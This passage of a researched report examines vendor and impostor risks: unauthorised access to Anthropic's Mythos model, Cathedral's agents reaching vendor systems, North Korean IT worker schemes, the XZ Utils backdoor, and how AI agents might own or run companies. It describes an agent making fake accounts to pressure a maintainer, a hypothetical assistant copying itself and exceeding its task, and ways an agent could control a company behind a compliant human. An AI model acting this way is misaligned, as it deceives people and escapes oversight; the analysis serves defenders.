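Tata Consultancy Services works for many other large companies and said that the attack had affected none of them. If impostors did fool the help desk, this is to be expected, because resetting a shop manager's password gives them only what that manager can reach at Marks and Spencer. The harm to that one customer can still be enormous, even though the intruder gets only a small part of what the vendor could reach. REvil, by contrast, controlled the tool that the providers used for all their clients.

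### Two incidents at Anthropic

Two incidents in 2026 involved vendors of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and around 40 other organisations. A small group in a private Discord chat was using the model the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

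One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The details helped them guess the model's web address. If they needed only the address and the credentials to get in, the credentials probably gave access to more than the models the contractor had been hired to evaluate, which would violate the principle of least privilege.

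Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. This offers limited reassurance, because the group was using the model that Anthropic was trying to restrict. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but said the group had not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks after the launch.

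David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Vetting each organisation has limited effect when each then gives access to dozens of its own people.

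The second incident involved AI agents. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a months-old security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had been testing Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outside researchers look for and report flaws. In a draft report that the *Washington Post* reviewed in October, Cathedral said its agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents went through flaws in software that Anthropic got from other companies for everyday work such as sales and human resources. Chowdhary adds that the vendors' names are not public.

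Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day, according to a spokesperson quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. The spokesperson also said there was no evidence anyone else had used the flaws.

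The two companies disagree mainly about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the implications for national security, while Cathedral's report calls the findings a "wake-up call for every company in America". Their descriptions of what the agents reached are mostly compatible, since one would expect human resources systems to contain salaries and job offers. Nobody claims that Anthropic lost model weights, which would let someone else run the model. But Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models could still be valuable to a competitor, and staff records could help an impostor sound convincing.

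Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its testing. Cathedral replies that it followed good practice in security research by accessing as little data as possible. That doesn't answer the accusation, because researchers can access very little data and still not disclose all of their testing.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have a stake in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells security and has raised $160 million, so an alarming result is good advertising. Yildirim also notes that one of Cathedral's founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic has an incentive to make the incident look minor.

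Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If that's right, the "under 12 hours" figure leaves out those days, and the agents got in through vendors' software only after the direct approach failed. The claim makes Anthropic's engineering look good, but it fits a wider pattern. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, called the risk from outside applications connected to company systems an enormous problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

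### Would an owner reach as far as an intruder?

Intruders broke in by technical means in four of these six cases and by deceiving people at Marks and Spencer. Only the Mythos Preview case involved someone a vendor had really hired, and the intruder did not own the vendor in any of the six.

A provider's passwords open the same systems whoever uses them, so Cloud Hopper and Kaseya are good evidence of what a hostile owner could reach. An owner would be harder to catch than an intruder. APT10 had to plant malicious software to get its passwords, and FireEye caught the SolarWinds intruders after noticing an unfamiliar phone. An owner already has the passwords and can openly register phones for new staff.

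Some of the usual protections would also stop working. A careful provider gives each technician access to only a few customers' systems and uses different passwords for each customer. This limits what a thief can reach with one stolen login, but the provider's owner can ask for every login. Rules for managed service providers, such as those in the European Union's NIS2 directive, also focus mainly on protecting providers against outsiders.

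Buying a managed service provider would give access to far fewer businesses than REvil's attack did. REvil could hit dozens of providers at once because they were all Kaseya customers running software with the same flaws. A buyer would get only the clients of the provider it bought, perhaps 25 businesses. Matching REvil's reach would take about 60 such purchases, or the purchase of Kaseya itself.

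Buying a company that high up the supply chain is expensive. In 2025, the private equity firm Turn/River Capital bought SolarWinds in an ordinary commercial deal for about $4.4 billion, nearly 20,000 times the estimated price of Essential Plugin. A buyer with a few hundred thousand dollars could get shallow access to a very large number of websites, or deep access to a few dozen small businesses. Deep access to thousands of large organisations costs billions, unless the buyer finds a badly underpriced vendor.

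An owner also has to deal with employees. At a firm of six technicians, one of them might well ask why the new owner wants copies of every client's backups, whereas REvil did not have to explain itself to anyone at the providers. Replacing the technicians would remove the witnesses, but customers who are used to calling a particular person would notice.

A typical break-in at a vendor probably reaches fewer clients than these famous cases did. People remember the Kaseya attack partly because it closed Swedish supermarkets, and a provider that catches an intruder before any client is harmed has little reason to announce it.

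Of the six cases, only Cathedral's is known to have involved AI agents. Its agents worked for people who had chosen the target, and they found flaws in vendors' software under a programme that allowed testing. They didn't apply to a vendor for work, bid for a contract or negotiate a purchase. Their success is evidence that agents can exploit the access vendors have, but it is very little evidence of whether an agent could get a customer to hire it or an owner to sell.

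## How have impostors passed as vendors, contractors or contributors?

Hundreds of American companies have hired North Korean programmers without knowing it. The programmers work remotely, many of them from China or Russia, under stolen, invented or borrowed American identities. Their government takes an estimated 85–90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The US has prosecuted many of the Americans who helped them, so there is a detailed public record of how these impostors get hired.

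### North Korean IT workers

The worker poses as an American and applies for a remote job. In one large case, according to the Justice Department, workers often got these jobs through temporary staffing firms or other contracting organisations. The employer sends a work laptop to what it believes is the new hire's home. A paid helper who lives there keeps the laptop online and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the logins appear to come from an ordinary American house. Investigators call a home with many such laptops a laptop farm.

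Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, or one for every four or five companies, and brought in more than $17 million. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops and notes matching each one to a company and an identity. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

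The Justice Department (2026) announced the newest indictment, of 14 people, on 13 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that the defendants placed workers at more than 70 US companies and brought in about $3 million. The department also said that in September FBI agents seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices in an operation at more than 40 homes in Texas. That is an average of fewer than five devices per home, compared with Chapman's 90 laptops. Some of the homes were only suspected laptop farms, so the average at real ones may be higher. The FBI says the North Korean teams now prefer many small farms, so that losing one matters less.

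Chapman's case, the October indictment, five guilty pleas from November 2025 and a Massachusetts case described below account for about $27 million over several years. The US Treasury estimates that the schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Prosecutors have therefore documented only a small part of the activity, possibly the part where people were careless.

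#### Helpers and front companies

In the Massachusetts case, two Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, set up three shell companies with names like Hopana Tech and Independent Lab. The companies had bank accounts but no staff or business. They made the workers look like employees of legitimate American firms and received millions of dollars from the real employers. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme involved more than 100 companies and at least 80 stolen identities, and brought North Korea over $5 million. In April 2026 the department announced sentences of nine years for Kejia Wang and almost eight for Zhenxing Wang.

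Another helper, Erick Prince, acted as a vendor. His company, Taggcar, contracted to supply "certified" IT workers to American businesses, although he knew that the workers were abroad and using false identities. The Justice Department says he earned more than $89,000. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that prosecutors in the October 2026 case also describe a shell company. A customer who checked only that such a company existed would not have learned that it was a shell.

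Most helpers earned little. The Wangs and four other Americans shared nearly $700,000, at most 14 cents for every dollar their scheme made for North Korea. Three men sentenced in Georgia earned much less. Their scheme took in about $1.28 million in wages, of which Alexander Travis, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, the second man at least $4,500, and the third at least $3,450. The court ordered the third man to forfeit $681,926, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*.

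Most of these workers seem to have wanted the wages, but they also got access to systems. One of the Wangs' associates abroad spent over two months in 2024 getting into files at a Californian defence contractor, including export-controlled technical data. The FBI says the workers almost always take data, if only because most of them must record their screens to show their managers what they did that day. Some threaten to publish what they have taken if the employer doesn't pay.

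#### Which checks worked

Chapman's indictment describes workers trying three times to get into two US government agencies. Prosecutors quoted by CNN (2024) said those attempts were "discovered and thwarted". Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland got much further by going through a contractor.

In January 2023 a man in Shenyang, China, sent a Virginia technology company a résumé in the name of Vong, a Maryland man. The résumé claimed a degree and 16 years of experience, but Vong had no degree and no experience in software. Vong attended the online interview himself and showed the chief executive his own driving licence and US passport. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised a government identity card for him. The man in Shenyang then did the programming until July. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced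 for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, several of Vong's other employers also hired him out to government agencies, and his associates used sensitive government systems from China.

Direct applications sometimes succeed too. Alger (2026) reports in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that in August 2026 the FBI was investigating how a federal agency came to hire a North Korean remote worker.

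An applicant with a stolen identity passes checks on paper. Chapman and others allegedly falsified the forms that employers use to confirm a person's right to work, according to the trade publication HR Dive. An in-person meeting would probably have stopped these applicants, since the worker was on another continent. A rule that the company ships laptops only to the address on the employee's identity documents might also have stopped them. The FBI recommended both measures in July 2025. It also suggested comparing bank details across employees, because one helper may be collecting several people's wages.

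A borrowed identity passes most of these checks. The Georgia men got workers through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Vong could have met the chief executive in person and shown the same passport. That would have correctly established his identity, but someone else was doing the work. Calling the university on his résumé or watching him program for an hour would have exposed him.

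For this reason the FBI now recommends "identity in depth", which means repeating identity checks throughout employment and combining several weak signs before drawing a conclusion. It warns that aggressive controls are unusually likely to flag honest remote workers, who often behave like impostors. Lists of suspicious names are especially unreliable, since a listed name may belong to a victim of identity theft.

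The Justice Department rarely explains in its announcements what first exposed a worker, but it does make clear why the cases grew so large once investigators had found a helper. Investigators used Chapman's laptops and notes to identify hundreds of employers at once, most of whom had presumably noticed nothing.

### XZ Utils

An open-source project, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve, usually asks contributors for much less than an employer does. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it more or less alone for years.

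In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful improvements. The following spring, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens started complaining on the project's mailing list that updates came too slowly and that Collin should let someone else take over. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and soon began publishing releases. The Kumar and Ens accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and many researchers suspect that the same people ran all three accounts. Nobody has publicly established who they were.

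In February 2024, over two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor. It would have let anyone with the right key run commands on many Linux machines through the remote-login service.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor five weeks later while testing database software. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. CISA told users the same day to go back to an earlier version. The backdoor had mainly reached test versions of Linux, so few organisations were running it on important machines.

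Jia Tan passed the check that open-source developers care about most, which is whether someone's work is good. Checking identity documents might not have helped, because if a government was behind the account, as many suspect, it could have put forward a real programmer with real documents. Checking the release itself would have been more likely to expose the backdoor. Part of the backdoor was in the packaged version that Jia Tan published but not in the project's public code, so someone who rebuilt the package from that code and compared the two would have found a difference. Requiring a second maintainer to approve each release would also have helped, provided that person wasn't another of Jia Tan's accounts.

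Pressure to appoint a new maintainer can be a warning sign. In April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation reported a similar approach. Several emails had urged OpenJS to fix unspecified security problems in a popular JavaScript project and to appoint the sender, who had little previous involvement, as a maintainer. OpenJS refused.

### Evaldas Rimasauskas

Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, wanted his victims' money and never needed access to their systems. But he found a way to receive payments made out to someone else, a problem any false vendor has.

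Google and Facebook both bought hardware from Quanta Computer, a large Taiwanese manufacturer. Evaldas Rimasauskas registered a company with the same name in Latvia and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Between 2013 and 2015, employees who regularly paid the real supplier followed emailed instructions, seemingly from that supplier, to send payments to the new accounts. When the banks wanted an explanation for the large transfers, they received forged invoices, contracts and letters that appeared to be signed by the victims' executives. Prosecutors put the total at more than $120 million. In December 2019, a New York court sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison.

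The name on the account matched the name on the invoice, and the company existed, so neither check would have exposed the fraud. A call to the real Quanta, on a number the customer already had, would have ended it. Requiring such a call before changing a supplier's bank details takes almost no effort.

Google later said it had detected the fraud and alerted the authorities, though the indictment doesn't explain how the fraud was discovered. Both companies said they had recovered money. Similar frauds remain common. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2024.

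### What AI makes cheaper

Written applications are the easiest part of an impostor's work for AI to take over. In July 2026, 11 governments issued a joint alert about North Korean workers that listed profiles that read like inaccurate machine translation as a warning sign. Current models translate well, so that sign will help catch fewer impostors. According to Baker McKenzie, the governments also said that the workers increasingly use AI to hide their identities.

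AI has also made it easier to run many personas, because software can keep each one's history and writing style consistent, which would be tedious for a person running twenty. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, an AI agent made fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer, much as Kumar and Ens had pressured Collin.

Impostors already use synthetic faces, although the evidence is less dramatic than the headlines. The International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers as North Korean Hackers 'WaterPlum' Use AI* (2026) describes a group that posed as employers and used face swaps in fake recruitment to target job seekers. The group infected at least 30,000 devices and transferred $10.71 million in cryptocurrency to North Korea.

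Another North Korean group mostly uses real faces. Its members take over someone's messaging account, invite that person's contacts to a fake video meeting and play a webcam recording that they secretly made of the account's owner. They claim there is a sound problem, so they don't have to imitate the owner's voice, and type instructions for a "fix" that installs malware. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) puts the group's thefts at more than $400 million in 18 months. The group has begun making deepfakes of well-known people in the cryptocurrency business, but the FBI says it still relies "overwhelmingly" on stolen video. In 2026 it also lured the maintainer of a major JavaScript library into one of these meetings and came close to compromising the library's many users. This deception took far less time than the two years Jia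 Tan spent earning Collin's trust.

Voices have also become easy to fake. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages.

There is less evidence on patience. In some of the webcam cases the hackers waited months, or more than a year, before stealing anything, so people can also be patient when they have many other victims to work on while they wait. An AI agent could keep sending useful code to a project throughout the wait at little cost. There is no public record of an agent keeping up a false identity for as long as Jia Tan did, but agents capable of such work are so new that few could have had the time.

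The North Korean teams still pay people for some work that AI might be able to do. In October 2026 the FBI reported that they hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for jobs by hand, attend interviews and do the programming. The freelancers may be cheap enough to keep using, or employers may have become better at spotting automated applications.

### What still needs a person

*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a cell that the investigations firm Nisos infiltrated. The cell used AI for its interviews but still depended on a laptop farm in the United States. The court cases suggest this is because several ordinary steps in hiring or paying someone require a physical presence, an address or an account in a real person's name.

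| Step | What an impostor needs | How impostors have managed it |
|---|---|---|
| Written application | Convincing text | Workers or paid freelancers wrote it |
| Video interview | A plausible face and voice | Helpers appeared on camera |
| Passport shown on camera | A document and a matching face | Vong showed his own |
| Drug test or fingerprinting | A body | Helpers went in person |
| Delivery of a work laptop | An address and someone to plug it in | Helpers ran laptop farms |
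| Wages or invoice payments | A bank account | Helpers and shell companies opened accounts |

AI can now do the first step and much of the second. It can forge a passport image for the third, but an employer can catch the forgery by checking the document with the authority that issued it. The last three steps still involve a person, although that person need not be the impostor or even know who the impostor is. North Korean teams advertise on ordinary job boards for people to host a laptop or sit an interview, and the FBI says the teams look for Americans who are short of money. An AI agent with funds could post the same advertisements.

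Physical checks therefore make impersonation more expensive and riskier, but they don't prevent it. One address was enough for more than 90 of Chapman's laptops, so an impostor may need very few helpers for deliveries. Fingerprints are harder to share, since two employees with the same prints would look odd to anyone who compared them. Every helper is also a witness whom investigators can find and question. A criminal who uses an AI agent can meet some of these checks personally or through associates. An agent acting on its own would have to recruit strangers and trust them with the laptops and the money.

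A front company still needs a person to open its bank account, and some company registers now check the identity of its officers.

Unlike employers, volunteer software projects pay no wages and send out no laptops, so a contributor like Jia Tan may need only an email address and an account on a code-sharing site. Asking every contributor for fingerprints would drive away most of the volunteers the projects depend on. A project can instead require stronger proof of identity only from the few people who can publish releases, and have someone who has known the project for years compare each release with the public code.

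## Can an AI agent own a company, run one or sign a contract?

An AI agent can't own a company under US law because it isn't a legal person. A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and be sued. If an agent with access to money found the accounting practice's IT firm for sale, it could negotiate the whole deal, but the buyer would have to be a legal person, such as a human or a company that the agent controls in some way.

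Owning a company, managing it and signing contracts for it are separate roles. The owner must be a legal person. Whether the manager must be human depends on the kind of company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that the directors of a Delaware corporation must be human. A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible because its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets most of the rules for running it. AI agents already do parts of a manager's job, for instance at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop. Signing is the easiest role for software, which has been making contracts for decades.

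### Contracts that software signs

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. An everyday example is a stock-control system that orders paper from a supplier's website overnight.

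The contract binds the two businesses, because the programs are not legal persons. The Act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and people are generally responsible for what their tools do. The federal e-signature law of 2000 also accepts contracts made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In the 1999 comments, the drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent when that happened.

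*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent cases on how courts treat companies that leave decisions to software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a Californian federal court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, a company, so the case doesn't make software a legal agent.

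Whether a contract binds the company is harder to settle when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the accounting practice asks an agent to renew a software licence, and the agent also signs a contract that gives a new vendor administrator rights. The vendor will argue that the practice chose to let the agent deal on its behalf. The practice will reply that it never approved such a contract. With a human employee, a court would ask what the practice had led the vendor to believe about the employee's authority, but there are few rulings on how to apply that question to AI agents. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing contract, agency and injury law are not enough on their own, and that the law first needs ways to identify who is responsible, establish what authority the agent had, and make sure there is money to pay for harm.

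Blycha and colleagues write that technical identity systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person.

If an agent pursues a goal of its own and nobody deployed it to make a contract, there may be no party for the contract to bind. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents to use contracts and courts much as people do, even though they lack legal personhood. An agent would need a company to do so for its own purposes.

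### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing law already lets software control a company. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out four steps. First, a human founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. Second, the founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides. Third, the founder transfers to the company any machines the software runs on and any rights in the software. Fourth, the founder leaves, and the company then has no members.

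If this works, the company can own property, make contracts and sue, and no human has any say in its decisions. The software could be fairly simple, and Bayern's examples include a basic broker of cloud computing. But the software would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, found this alarming. LoPucki's 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities* argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest because people can go to prison. A company would also give software an identity under which it could trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was software. LoPucki wrote that human survival may depend on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. Bayern quotes this line, then sets the question of dangers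 aside.

The legal dispute is mostly about the founder's departure. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several critiques of the idea, doubts that courts would let an LLC continue after its only member leaves. Under the model LLC law that many states follow, a company dissolves by default after 90 consecutive days without members, so the founder would need an operating agreement that overrides this rule. Bayern summarizes Scherer as arguing that such a company might fit the literal wording of some LLC laws but would clearly violate their purpose, and that courts would stop it as they stop other technical abuses.

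Bayern has several replies. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that neither is ever without a member. Or human members could stay on under an agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to overrule the software, for instance by requiring more votes than they could assemble. Bayern also argues that one willing state would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Legislators could still change the LLC laws if they disliked this.

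No court seems to have ruled on such a company, so it is unclear who is right. Scherer's objection looks strongest against the memberless version, which depends on a court accepting something the drafters of LLC laws almost certainly never had in mind. It is weaker against the version with powerless members, because ordinary businesses also write agreements that end in deadlock, and judges are used to them.

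Bayern's most practical point for defenders of computer systems is that people can get much the same result by ignoring the law, which is very hard to detect. If a human member signs whatever an agent drafts, the agent is in control while the paperwork looks normal. The Wangs' shell companies for North Korean workers had real American owners and would also have passed a check of their paperwork. But all of Bayern's versions begin with a human founder, so an agent acting alone would need to find a person willing to set up the company, even if that person had no further involvement.

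### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owners would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass on narrower permissions to other agents, such as letting one order supplies and another only apply for loans. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate. Since the law would require identifiable human owners, anyone holding a signed contract could trace it to them.

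Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to explain why AI agents need to be identifiable. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the door, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. The paper calls it "thin" identity when an agent's action can be linked to a human. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart well enough to reward or punish the right one.

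Certificates would probably help less in that story than in a company purchase. An agent doesn't need a certificate to connect to a network, but it would need one to buy an IT firm in an A-corp's name or to accept a contract for administrator rights. It could avoid the requirement by using an ordinary company, which is presumably one reason Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates. The name behind the certificate would also have to be genuine. Many employers hired North Korean workers under stolen identities, so a register of A-corp owners would need better checks than those employers had.

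The proposal also relies on financial incentives to control AI managers. An agent needs funds and computing power whatever its goal, so it should avoid conduct that would make its company liable for damages. Over time, badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. This could work well for companies that expect to stay in business. It is much less reassuring if the owner or manager means to use the company only once, as with Essential Plugin's buyer, who gave up a profitable business for a few days of spam.

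### Delaware's draft law

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is considering something close to an A-corp. According to Delaware News, a resolution asked the state's AI Commission to draft legislation that would test AI agents in corporate governance. The draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

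No legislator had introduced the proposal as of 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Cyndie Romer, a state representative involved in the work, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. Its terms may therefore change a good deal.

#### One member and an AI manager

Each AIC would have exactly one member, and the member would appoint an AI agent as manager. The member could in principle be a human or a Delaware company, but for now only Delaware entities could apply to take part, so a human would have to set up a company first. The AIC's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it. Its public certificate of formation would name the member and state that an AI agent runs the business.

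The draft rules out both of Bayern's main devices. An AIC without a member dissolves, and one AIC can't be the member of another. But the second rule covers only direct ownership. An AIC could apparently own an ordinary Delaware LLC, which could then be the member of a second AIC. The committee that admits applicants could close this gap by requiring each applicant to name the humans who ultimately own it, since the draft lets the committee ask for further information.

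The member would have to fund the AIC at the start and keep it funded. The company's assets would have to exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. The company would also need at least that amount in cash. The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action it takes.

In return, the member would not normally have to pay the AIC's debts. This protection would not cover a member who used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or who let it do business they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. If the AIC was underfunded when it caused harm, a victim could also try to hold the member responsible for the agent's actions.

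The draft also addresses intent, which is difficult to prove when software acts. It presumes that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen, and that the AIC knows whatever its agent knows. A customer who accused an AIC of lying to win a contract would therefore start with an advantage in a Delaware court. The presumptions would not change federal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

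#### The supervised trial

At first, AICs could exist only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state exempts approved companies from some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would decide whom to admit, and its members would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut their agent down. Officials could suspend a participant immediately and order the AIC dissolved.

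Under the draft's definitions, an AIC in the trial could deal only with other entities, such as the accounting practice, and not with individual consumers. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can, from providing coding services to filing lawsuits. So an AIC could presumably be a vendor, or buy one, if its statement of purpose covered that. Before dealing with a customer, it would have to disclose who was behind the test, when the test would end and that Delaware did not endorse it.

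A customer could find out about a change of control more easily than with most companies. A member could transfer only its entire interest, and the transfer would take effect only once the public certificate named the new member. But if the member is itself a company, someone could buy that company without changing the certificate. Requiring any sale of the member to be reported to the state and to current customers would deal with this.

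Records that participants submit to the state, including their periodic reports, would be exempt from public-records law, so the public would learn less about how the tests were going. Officials could share the records with other regulators, and the committee would have to publish a final report after the last test. Until then, a customer deciding whether to give an AIC access to its network could not request the company's record of failures. This seems inconsistent with a promise by Patrick Callahan, a member of the AI Commission, who said at a meeting covered by GovTech that the trial would involve regulators "and the public" from the start. Legislators could limit the exemption to trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and have the state publish a short notice of each serious incident.

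### Objections to the Delaware plan

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026 to request documents on safety assessments and on industry's involvement in the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told the *Financial Times* that the liability protection seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

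The funding duty may make the protection weaker than it looks. Suppose an AIC has $300,000 in assets and $100,000 in debts, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than $100,000. If it then loses a lawsuit and owes another $1 million, it needs more than $1.2 million in assets, so the member must add over $900,000. Creditors can enforce this duty under the Delaware House of Representatives draft. Read literally, the duty would make the member pay for most of the harm, although under another clause the AIC's debts are the AIC's alone. A court might resolve the conflict either way. Legislators could avoid the question by requiring a fixed amount of insurance, which would also let customers know how much money was available if something went wrong.

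Supporters think refusing to create such companies would be worse. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), by the founder of the AI company Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State, argues that people will let agents run businesses whatever the law says, and that a legal identity would at least make the agents' conduct traceable and give victims someone to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the business to move offshore if there is no careful American version. In Argentina, President Javier Milei has suggested a "non-human corporation" for entities run by AI agents or robots.

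Their argument is most convincing for businesses that want to be open about using an agent. Someone who wanted to hide an agent's role would be unlikely to choose a company with "AIC" in its name and a state committee monitoring it. An ordinary LLC, with a human member who signs what the agent prepares, doesn't attract that attention. The AIC might therefore make honest AI-run vendors easier to check but do little about vendors that hide an agent's role.

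The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points to a conflict of interest, since the plan's two public advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it. The state also has a financial interest. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to state revenues, of which companies already provide about a third, or more than $2 billion a year. The gain would probably be small at first, since 20,000 AICs paying the draft's annual tax of $1,000 would add only about 1% to that figure.

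The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, argues that the duties to keep funds, keep a log and inform customers don't determine whether a particular contract should bind the AIC. That is true of those duties, but the draft also makes the AI manager the company's agent and leaves general legal principles to fill the gaps. A court could therefore ask what the other side had good reason to believe, as it would with a human manager.

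The draft doesn't clearly make the member's protection conditional on the log, although the newsletter describes it that way. Under the draft, failing to observe formalities is not by itself a reason to hold the member liable, so a member might well keep the protection after the agent stopped keeping records. Making the protection depend on the log would give members a reason to check it. In an investigation of a break-in through an AI-run vendor, the log could be the best evidence of what the agent did.

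### ClawBank and Manfred

A small American company called ClawBank announced on 1 May 2026 that an AI agent, Manfred, had formed a company by itself. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, a firm that sells infrastructure for cryptocurrency services, reports that Manfred filled in the tax authority's Form SS-4 and received an employer identification number, which identifies a US business for tax purposes. Manfred then reportedly opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. According to the post, no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers into the form.

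An LLC comes into existence when a state accepts its formation papers, not when it receives a tax number. The tax authority advises founders to form the LLC before they apply for a number. The application must name a "responsible party", a human with a taxpayer number who ultimately controls the entity.

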